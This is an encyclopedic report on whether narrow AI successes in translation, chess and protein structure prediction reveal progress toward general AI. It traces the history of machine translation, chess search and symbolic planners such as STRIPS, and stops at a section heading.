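# Narrow AI and the ability to plan: translation, chess, protein structure and the forecasting of general AI

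## What "narrow", "general" and "planning" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that performs one well-defined task. A chess engine chooses moves, a machine translation system turns text in one language into text in another, and AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The best programs of each kind match or beat skilled people at the task and can do nothing else. By contrast, most researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do more or less any mental work that people can do.

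For decades observers have asked how much success at a narrow task reveals about the distance to AGI. Much of the answer depends on planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance what they would lead to, and revising it when things turn out differently. Translation requires little or no planning. Chess requires a great deal, but a program that plans very well in chess cannot organise a holiday. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, have since taken over many tasks from specialised programs, and people now ask the same model to translate a document and to plan a week's work. Experiments are needed to determine how well such a model plans, and their results have changed quickly.

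### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system has a fixed kind of input, a fixed kind of output and a fixed measure of success, all of which people choose before the program runs. In translation, the input might be an Italian text, the output an English text, and the measure how faithful bilingual readers judge the translation to be. In protein structure prediction, the input is a sequence of amino acids, the output is a set of atomic positions, and the measure is how far those positions are from the ones measured in laboratories. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including ones that nobody built it for.

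The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, makes nearly the same distinction. Its glossary defines narrow AI as systems that perform "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and gives chess as an example. But the report also counts AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, and designing small ring-shaped protein fragments. AlphaFold 3 is still much less general than a chatbot that can write both poems and software. The difference between narrow and general seems to be one of degree, and reasonable people can classify the same program differently.

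### A grid for skill and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems separately on performance and generality, which are easy to confuse. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's written English is judged only against that of fluent speakers. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The two ratings form a grid, shown here with some of the paper's 2023 examples.

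| Performance | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
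| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess machine Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, the game player AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | none yet |

The requirement for a general system is much stricter because it must reach a given level on most tasks, not just one. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they were weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. General systems have since improved, and by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems were passing licensing exams in law and medicine and answering PhD-level science questions as well as specialists.

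The bottom row of the narrow column shows how a program can be superhuman and still be far from AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to "superintelligence" and excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each surpasses people in a single domain. Morris and colleagues also required systems in the general column to have what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help, because nobody can tune a system in advance for every use that people will find for it. A general system therefore has to be able to learn what its makers left out.

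The grid has only two columns, which is awkward for a case like AlphaFold 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify such systems, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They did say that a claim of generality can be refuted by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

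Morris and colleagues deliberately rated what a system achieves and ignored how it does so, which is the most important omission for this report. As a result, Stockfish, which looks ahead through possible moves, shares a cell with AlphaFold, which does not look ahead.

### The parts of planning

Suppose the tourist office in Canberra has its brochure translated into Italian, and someone in Trento, Italy, reads it and decides to visit. Translating the brochure and organising the trip are both everyday tasks for an educated adult, but only organising the trip requires a plan.

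*The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) works through the example of a journey from Trento to Canberra. It describes planning as choosing and organising actions for a purpose, which requires an ability to predict what the actions will do. The traveller's goal is to be in Canberra. The traveller also has a world model, meaning whatever one uses to predict the result of an action, such as timetables, fares and the knowledge that a train from Trento can reach an airport at Verona or Milan. With these the traveller can search, comparing sequences of trains, flights and buses before buying any ticket. When a delay in Hong Kong makes the traveller miss the last connection out of Sydney, the rest of the plan needs revision.

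The traveller leaves home with much of the plan still unmade. He or she can decide later where to have lunch at Milan airport and how to get from the terminal in Sydney to the bus. Ghallab and colleagues hold that a plan should stay partial as long as a possible mistake would cause less trouble than the modelling and information-gathering needed to rule it out.

Translation has none of this structure. Writing an Italian sentence does not move anybody closer to Australia or close off another route, and no later event forces the translator to think again. Many translation programs compare several candidate wordings before choosing one, which looks a little like search, but they are comparing text and do not need to predict how their choice would affect the world. In their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016), Ghallab, Nau and Traverso make a similar distinction when they set aside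 purely internal computations, such as adding two and three, because these do not change the state of the world. They admit that the distinction is less clear for software than for a robot.

Even purposeful action in the physical world can require little planning. The textbook contrasts a bird that moves its eyes and head to follow a target, which is a reaction, with one that bends a wire into a hook to reach food, which requires some grasp of what the hook will later do. Vending machines and driverless trains also work on their own with very little deliberation, because their designers deliberated beforehand and arranged the surroundings so that only foreseen variations occur. This earlier work by people is a large part of why narrow systems get so far without planning. A robot lawnmower, for example, copes with a reasonable range of lawns, but on a slope steeper than its designer allowed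 for, it may stop working properly, and a person has to take over.

### Three grades of planning

Systems that do plan differ in how much people hand to them ready-made. Three grades are worth keeping apart.

The most restricted grade of planning is search inside one fixed game, such as chess. A chess engine's programmers supply the board, the legal moves and the aim of checkmate, so the engine starts with a goal and an exact world model. It only has to examine possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It also revises its plan by searching again after each move by the opponent.

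Planning from a supplied description is broader. The program can take a new problem each time, but a person must first describe the objects, starting state, goal and possible actions in a formal language. Each action has preconditions and effects. "Take the train from Trento to Verona" might have the preconditions that the traveller is in Trento and holds a ticket, and the effect that the traveller is in Verona. Given a different description, the same program can route parcels or schedule a factory. Ghallab and colleagues complained that such descriptions are often too abstract to be very useful to anyone who has to act on them, and that researchers had put more effort into faster search than into better predictions.

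In the most demanding grade, planning without a full description, the system must itself find out the rules, the goal or the available steps. A clear example is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test by the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win in few moves. *ARC-AGI-3* divides this job into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with its execution, and only the last part is planning in the chess engine's sense.

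*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) contrasts this situation with producing a correct output from a fixed input. Here the system must decide what evidence to gather and act while it is still unsure. It also cannot fully check its guesses about the rules. The best available check is to replay past actions in the guessed model and compare its predictions with what happened, which cannot test predictions about anything that has not happened yet.

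Most of the journey to Canberra also belongs in this grade. No file lists every bus, queue and form the traveller will meet, and a description written in Trento would not have included the delay in Hong Kong. The grades do not rank problems by difficulty, since championship chess is far harder for a person than a trip to Australia but leaves much less to find out.

### What "cannot plan" means for each system

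Translation systems and protein structure predictors fall outside all three grades because they map an input to an output and choose no actions. When a biologist uses AlphaFold to look for a drug, the biologist decides which proteins to examine, which experiment to run next and what to do if it fails. Making AlphaFold more accurate would not bring it closer to planning, and broadening its scope need not either. AlphaFold 3, for example, handles more kinds of molecule than its predecessor but still chooses no actions.

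The same remark is false of a chess engine within chess. The engine has every part of planning, at superhuman strength, but it can't apply that ability elsewhere because it is limited to the world model people gave it. To make it plan a journey, someone would have to replace the board, the moves and the aim with a model of trains and airports, and also replace the methods for judging a chess position, which would leave little of the original engine.

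### Whether people are general

All of this uses human ability as the standard of generality, which some researchers think is a mistake. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with an imaginary AI that fails to multiply 317 by 913 and cannot memorise a phone number. Its makers reply that it is human-level, since most people fail at these things too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use chess to make a similar argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest player in history, yet a program that plays far better is not especially hard to write. They argue that people call Carlsen good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. They also argue that evolution gave humans a set of skills for surviving in the physical world, and that we mistake these skills for general intelligence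 because we cannot see our own blind spots.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues were not persuaded, because people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems with the time, memory and attention they actually have.

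Humans do seem to be specialists when measured against every computable task, as is everything else. But this matters less for forecasts about AI, which mostly concern the tasks that people do. The critics concede that humans can do or quickly learn a very wide range of those tasks. Carlsen loses to chess engines, but unlike them he can also book a flight. A collection of skills can still be general if the skills work together. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, one of which includes planning. They expect a system that is seriously weak in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

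Direct evidence on quick learning is hard to interpret. In the tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every one of the unfamiliar games, most of which take only a few minutes. But the designers kept only games that met their standard for human performance, so the perfect human score is partly a product of that selection. They also built the games from notions that come naturally to people, such as solid objects, gravity, and things that pursue goals, so Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly argue that the games fall within our specialised range. AI systems can now learn quickly within that range too. The best ones scored below 1% on the test in March 2026, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on the leaderboard on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

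## 1949 to 1997: translation and chess as tests of thought

In the late 1940s, when only a few electronic computers existed, translation and chess looked like the same kind of problem. Both take people years to learn, and neither seemed reducible to arithmetic. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949) suggested that if machines could play chess and even "think", one could be built to translate. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, admitted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a chess program might have no practical importance. But he hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for similar and more significant problems, including routing telephone calls, logical deduction and translation.

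Chess appealed to Shannon partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and partly because people generally believed that skilful play requires thinking. A good chess program would therefore force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. The Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* describes a broader hope of the period, that a computer able to play chess might also solve other problems that seemed to require human intelligence.

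### Translation as decoding

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had a less demanding idea of what translation involves. Wartime codebreakers had sometimes deciphered messages without knowing what language they were in, and Weaver wondered whether a Russian article could be treated as an English one written in code. In 1947 he suggested this to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation to be very promising. Weaver persisted, and in July 1949 he sent a memorandum to about thirty acquaintances. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential publication in the early days of machine translation.

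The obvious difficulty for machine translation was that many words have several meanings. Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. Seen alone, "fast" might mean rapid or motionless, and there is no way to tell which. If the hole is widened to show N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver expected a small N to be enough in mathematics or engineering, where most words have one meaning. He was pessimistic about literature and thought perfect translation "almost surely unattainable", but he believed a machine could keep its errors below some stated percentage. On this view, a translating machine would need statistics about words, and perhaps some logic, but no knowledge of the things the words describe.

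### Six rules and 250 words

The first public demonstration of machine translation took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University had worked with IBM to program one of its 701 computers, which was about the size of a tennis court. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and almost at once the printer produced English such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store.

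*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a very small system, with six rules and 250 vocabulary items, counting stems and endings separately, that translated a little over sixty sentences. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents and some code numbers, and the rules specified which codes the program should look for in neighbouring entries. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code directed the program to the next entry, the word's ending. If the ending was *-a*, the program chose "angle", and if it was *-ya*, "coal". The program translated the ending as "of", and another rule moved "of" in front of the noun. The program thus resolved the ambiguity correctly without any information about coal or angles.

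The team had chosen the sentences to suit the rules. None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence, and the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for the twenty or so sentences outside chemistry. Dostert nevertheless forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. Newspapers also reported that the machine would eventually be able to translate "She taxied her plane on the apron", although Hutchins could not establish that Dostert had said so. After receiving a large grant in 1956, the Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

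### "The box was in the pen"

The most famous argument that translation needs more than this came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher. When he opened the first conference on machine translation in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. He observed there that computers now solved equations that had seemed to require a gifted and highly trained brain. Bar-Hillel (1952), in *Mechanical Translation*, asked whether computers might also come to do other things reserved for intelligent minds. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, wrote that the translator of a novel needs imagination, some creative ability, and knowledge of the author's life and of the society in which the story takes place.

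In late 1958 Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the main American machine translation groups. He estimated that the field now employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time people worldwide and had spent about three million dollars that year. Many of these researchers felt that a working system was very close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called this an illusion. He thought it arose because researchers had solved many problems quickly and had not noticed that these were the simplest ones.

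Bar-Hillel gave his proof in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a small boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Most other languages use different words for these, so a translator has to choose between them. Every competent reader of English chooses the playpen without hesitation.

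Bar-Hillel argued that readers rely on knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. They therefore know that a toy box fits into only one kind of pen. No dictionary or program of the time supplied that fact. Grammar does not help, since both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Weaver had proposed looking at more of the surrounding words, but the rest of the story does not mention the size of anything, and a whole book might not either. A long enough context does settle the meaning, as Weaver said, but only for an intelligent reader. A program that noted only which words occur together would also go wrong. If the nearby word "inkstand" made it choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", it would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

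Colleagues usually replied that one could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that each new sentence would need a different fact, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. He called this idea "utterly chimerical" and did not think a larger memory would help. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People cannot store all these facts, so they infer them when they need them, and nobody had proposed a serious scheme for making a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

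Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a scientific article might contain none. But if they turn up at all, a translation service that promises human quality must have a person check the output. He also warned against assuming that the rest of the work would be easy once most of it was done. Suppose a program settles sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four. The number of possible versions has fallen from tens of thousands to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which looks close to success, but the remaining choices may take many times the effort already spent. He called this assumption the "80% fallacy". It was a forerunner of the "first-step fallacy" that later critics accused AI researchers of committing. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality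 of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

Readers clearly settle some ambiguities with knowledge that no dictionary contains. Bar-Hillel also claimed that no machine could have such knowledge, but his case for this is much weaker. He assumed that people would have to write down the facts and program the inferences, which was natural in 1960. His demonstration leaves out the possibility that a program might learn which things usually fit inside others from a very large amount of text, as later systems more or less did.

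The argument is about knowledge, not planning. If high-quality translation required general intelligence, it did so because texts can be about anything.

### What ALPAC measured

By the mid-1960s, American government agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. To find out what the money had produced, in 1964 they arranged for a committee of experts led by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text with no human translation or editing. By that definition, it concluded, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", and none was in immediate prospect.

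The committee drew on a study in which people read Russian scientific documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw output from the Air Force's machine, and the same output after a person had edited it. The figures below compare readers of the machine versions with readers of the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
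| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

A committee member, the psychologist John B. Carroll, ran his own experiment with three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book whose title means *Machine and Thought*. He had 36 people rate single sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The half who knew no Russian gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study.

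Machine translation was also more expensive than human translation. Edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 for outside translators, and another government service charged only $16 per thousand English words for work that experts judged better. There was no shortage of translators either, as that service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in an average month.

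ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting better translations from it soon. It also wanted separate spending on practical matters such as faster production, better ways of measuring quality, and computer-made glossaries for human translators. It unfairly compared the Georgetown sentences of 1954 with the output of machines ten years later, remarking that the earlier sentences read better. Hutchins points out that the Georgetown demonstration showcased a few chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate real articles. ALPAC's measurements did not depend on this comparison. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose", and American funding fell sharply.

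### "AI-complete"

ALPAC quoted experts including Victor Yngve of MIT, who had written that research had met a "semantic barrier" and that translation would not be adequate until the machine could "understand" the text. He added that he meant "understand" literally.

In the 1980s researchers began to call such problems "AI-complete", and translation became a standard example. The term is usually credited to Fanya Montalvo and is modelled on "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. By analogy, an AI-complete problem is one that nobody can solve without solving the central problem of AI, building a machine as generally intelligent as a person.

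The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it, and nobody had a comparable conversion for translation. The label expressed a judgement, based mainly on Bar-Hillel's argument that a translation machine would need a universal encyclopedia. Whether it applied also depended on how good the translation had to be. A reader who only wants to know whether a Russian paper is worth translating properly can tolerate a few mistranslations of words like "pen", and Weaver had asked only for a tolerable rate of error.

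### The early chess forecasts

Chess attracted bolder claims. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, described their chess program and suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their reasoning began with the size of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and Shannon had put the number of variations in a forty-move game at 10^120. A computer that examined a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. People play well while considering very few lines, so it was reasonable to suppose that a strong program would also have to select the few moves worth examining.

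In a lecture that Simon gave in November 1957 and published with Newell the next year, the two predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. In 1967 the best-known program, Mac Hack at MIT, was playing in human tournaments at the level of a modest amateur.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might well reply to an invitation to play that it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. His error about what sort of program would win matters more for understanding what narrow success reveals than Simon and Newell's error about the date.

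### How a chess program looks ahead

Shannon's paper already contained the method that won. A program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates how good the resulting position is, using a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score means White is ahead. Shannon warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side appears to be a queen ahead.

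The program then works backwards by a rule called minimax. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the program assumes that Black will answer each move with the reply that is worst for White. If f(i, j) is the score after White's move i and Black's reply j, White should choose the move i with the largest minimum f(i, j) over Black's replies. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The individual scores in the following table are invented, but they give the same values.

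| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +4 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

White plays A. Move C could lead to +5, but only if Black helped.

Plain minimax scores all nine positions. Several people in the 1950s, including John McCarthy, noticed that some of this work is unnecessary, and the shortcut they found is called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program examines the table from left to right and top to bottom. The first row shows that A guarantees White +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −7. Black will do at least that well, so B can be worth no more than −7 and cannot beat A, and the program skips B's other two replies. The first reply to C leads to +5, so C could still beat A. The second leads to −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third. It reaches the same decision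 as plain minimax after scoring six positions instead of nine.

In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best result White can already be sure of, and beta is the best Black can be sure of. Once alpha is at least as large as beta, one of the players has a better choice earlier on and will never allow the position to arise, so the program stops examining it.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had examined B first, then C and A, it would have had to score all nine positions. With b moves in each position and a search d half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side), a program that always examines the best moves first scores about 2 × b^(d/2) final positions instead of b^d. With 30 moves and a depth of four, that is about 1,800 instead of 810,000. Programmers therefore put much effort into guessing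 which moves to examine first.

Shannon also described a selective program that would examine only the moves that looked important, as a human player does. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, he and the other pioneers preferred this approach, and it remained more popular until the 1970s. By then, computers were fast enough and pruning efficient enough that programs examining nearly every move became stronger than selective ones. After that, progress in computer chess came less from studying how people think about chess and more from faster hardware.

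### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue was the culmination of this approach. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the 1997 version in a 2002 paper. The machine was a parallel computer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed solely for chess. In the longer searches of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could usually look about twelve half-moves ahead along every line of play, and much further along forcing lines such as a series of checks or captures.

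A rough calculation shows why Deep Blue needed both the hardware and the pruning. Twelve half-moves with 30 choices each lead to about 5 × 10^17 final positions, which would have taken Deep Blue more than 130 years to examine one by one. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering reduces the number to about 1.5 billion, which would take about twelve seconds. Real ordering is not perfect and the forcing lines took extra time, but the estimate suggests that a search this deep was feasible under tournament time limits.

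Deep Blue's evaluation function was a much larger version of Shannon's. The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, including open files for rooks, advanced pawns and the safety of the king, and the team set their values partly by hand and partly with automatic tools. Grandmasters helped test the machine and prepared a book of opening moves for it. Stored tables gave perfect play in endings with five or fewer pieces. Shannon had written in Scientific American in February 1950 that the chief weakness of a chess machine was that it would not learn by its mistakes. Deep Blue still largely had this weakness, and people adjusted the program between games.

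Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the return match in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games are not much evidence about which player was stronger, and Kasparov played below his usual standard. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn, and he lost the last one in 19 moves after a mistake in the opening. He asked for another match, but IBM retired the machine. The question of which was stronger soon lost its interest, because later programs on ordinary computers surpassed the best human players.

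### Racing fruit flies

The forecast of Simon and Newell had come true thirty years late, and Shannon's choice was now a real one. Most commentators chose to narrow the meaning of "thinking". Hofstadter had already done so in 1996, after Kasparov lost a single game to an earlier version of Deep Blue. He told the *New York Times* that he used to believe chess required thought and now realised that it did not. He said that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that it was possible to play chess well without thinking deeply, just as it was possible to fly without flapping wings. A year later, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He thought that denying that Deep Blue really thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane really flies. But McDermott, too, considered the machine unintelligent in a broader sense, because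 it could not hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, was unhappy for another reason. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap, simple and quick to breed. McCarthy liked the comparison but thought his colleagues had wasted the opportunity. In a 1997 review for *Science*, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He wanted to know how people find good moves while examining so few positions, and he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing power to make programmers study that question.

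His complaint is fair when applied to the wider hopes for chess. Deep Blue planned at the highest level, but most of its criteria for judging positions came from people and were useful only in chess. Similar methods produced champion-level programs for checkers and Othello, which also have small boards and positions that are fairly easy to score. They failed even at Go, where a player typically has about 250 possible moves and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. In the late 1990s a strong player could give the best Go programs a head start of 25 stones and still win. The programs that eventually beat the Go champions learned to evaluate positions for themselves. Deep Blue contributed nothing to translation, which Shannon had hoped chess would help to mechanise. Progress in translation in the 1990s came from programs that learned from large collections of existing translations.

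## 1957 to 2010: programs that plan from a formal description

While chess programmers refined criteria that were useful only in chess, other researchers tried to write a program that could plan in any subject. In 1957, the year of Simon's chess forecast, Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on a program that kept its problem-solving method separate from its information about any particular problem. They named it the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) set out the design.

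GPS used means-ends analysis, in which the program looks for an action that reduces the difference between the present situation and the goal. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal, which the program treats in the same way. For the traveller in Trento who wants to be in Canberra, the difference is distance, and a flight reduces it. Flights leave only from airports, so the next goal is to reach one. A train can do that, but it requires a ticket. By working back from the goal, the program avoids considering most actions, such as trips to Bolzano, that it would have to examine if it looked ahead from Trento as a chess engine does.

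GPS solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and proved simple theorems in logic. But people had to describe each subject in a form it could use and supply a table showing which actions reduce which differences, so they did part of the thinking themselves. Newell called such general strategies "weak methods". Earl Sacerdoti, who worked on planning in the 1970s, judged that in practice they were not enough for problems of any significant complexity.

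### Shakey and STRIPS

The project that most influenced later work on planning began with a robot. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed a machine that could find its way between rooms and rearrange simple objects (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). It was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch sensors, a range finder and a television camera, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that people called it Shakey because the camera shook so much when the robot moved.

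A planner for Shakey had to predict what each action would do. An earlier SRI program, by Cordell Green, planned by proving theorems in formal logic. If a robot pushes a box across a room, it does not follow logically that the walls, the doors and the other boxes are still where they were. Someone has to state this for every action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged. Because of this difficulty, known as the frame problem, Green's program could solve only trivial problems.

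Fikes and Nilsson (1971) got around the problem in *STRIPS* by assuming that an action changes only the facts its description mentions. For each action, their program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, needed the preconditions, an add list of the facts the action makes true, and a delete list of the facts it makes false. For example, the robot can push a box from m to n only if the robot and the box are both at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

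In symbols, let S be the set of facts that are true before the action. If S includes all the preconditions, the set of facts afterwards is

(S ∪ add) \ delete

which means S with the added facts put in and the deleted facts then taken out. A plan is a sequence of actions, each of them possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every goal fact. In their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and other researchers took many years to make it precise. It was still the basis of most research on automatic planning for decades.

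STRIPS searched by means-ends analysis but did not need a handmade table of differences. It tried to prove the goal from the current facts, and if the proof failed, it looked for actions whose add lists contained what was missing. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high to reach. STRIPS took 113 seconds to produce a plan: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again and turn on the light. The plan works, though the first climb is unnecessary. Shakey could not have carried it out because it could not climb boxes or turn on lights.

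### The Sussman anomaly

A three-block puzzle showed a deeper weakness in this way of searching. Gerald Sussman, a doctoral student at MIT, described it in 1973, and Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, analysed how planners failed on it. At the start, block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Here are three of the possible moves in STRIPS form, where "clear" means a block has nothing on it.

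| Move | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| B from the table to C | B is on the table; B and C are clear | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| A from the table to B | A is on the table; A and B are clear | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

STRIPS relied on the assumption that goals could be achieved one after another. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B. To achieve "B on C", it must then take A off B, move B onto C and put A back, which makes five moves in all. Starting with "B on C" takes seven moves if the planner keeps treating the goals separately. The first move puts B on C, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and the planner has to take the pile apart to reach it.

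The best plan has only three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. To find it, the planner has to begin work on "A on B" by clearing A, then put B on C, and then return to the first goal. A planner that finishes one goal before starting the other cannot find this plan. Sussman's own program, HACKER, could detect that a step had undone an earlier achievement, and would then try the goals in the opposite order. Since both orders fail, it ended up with the same plan as STRIPS.

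Wasted moves are harmless with blocks, but some mistakes can't be undone. Tate gave the example of swapping the values in two registers of a computer. Copying one value over the other achieves half of the goal but destroys the value needed for the other half. Tate's program INTERPLAN handled such conflicts by moving the troublesome subgoal earlier in the plan, and it found the three-move solution in about two seconds. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, instead left the order of actions open until there was a reason to fix it.

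### An evaluation function for any problem

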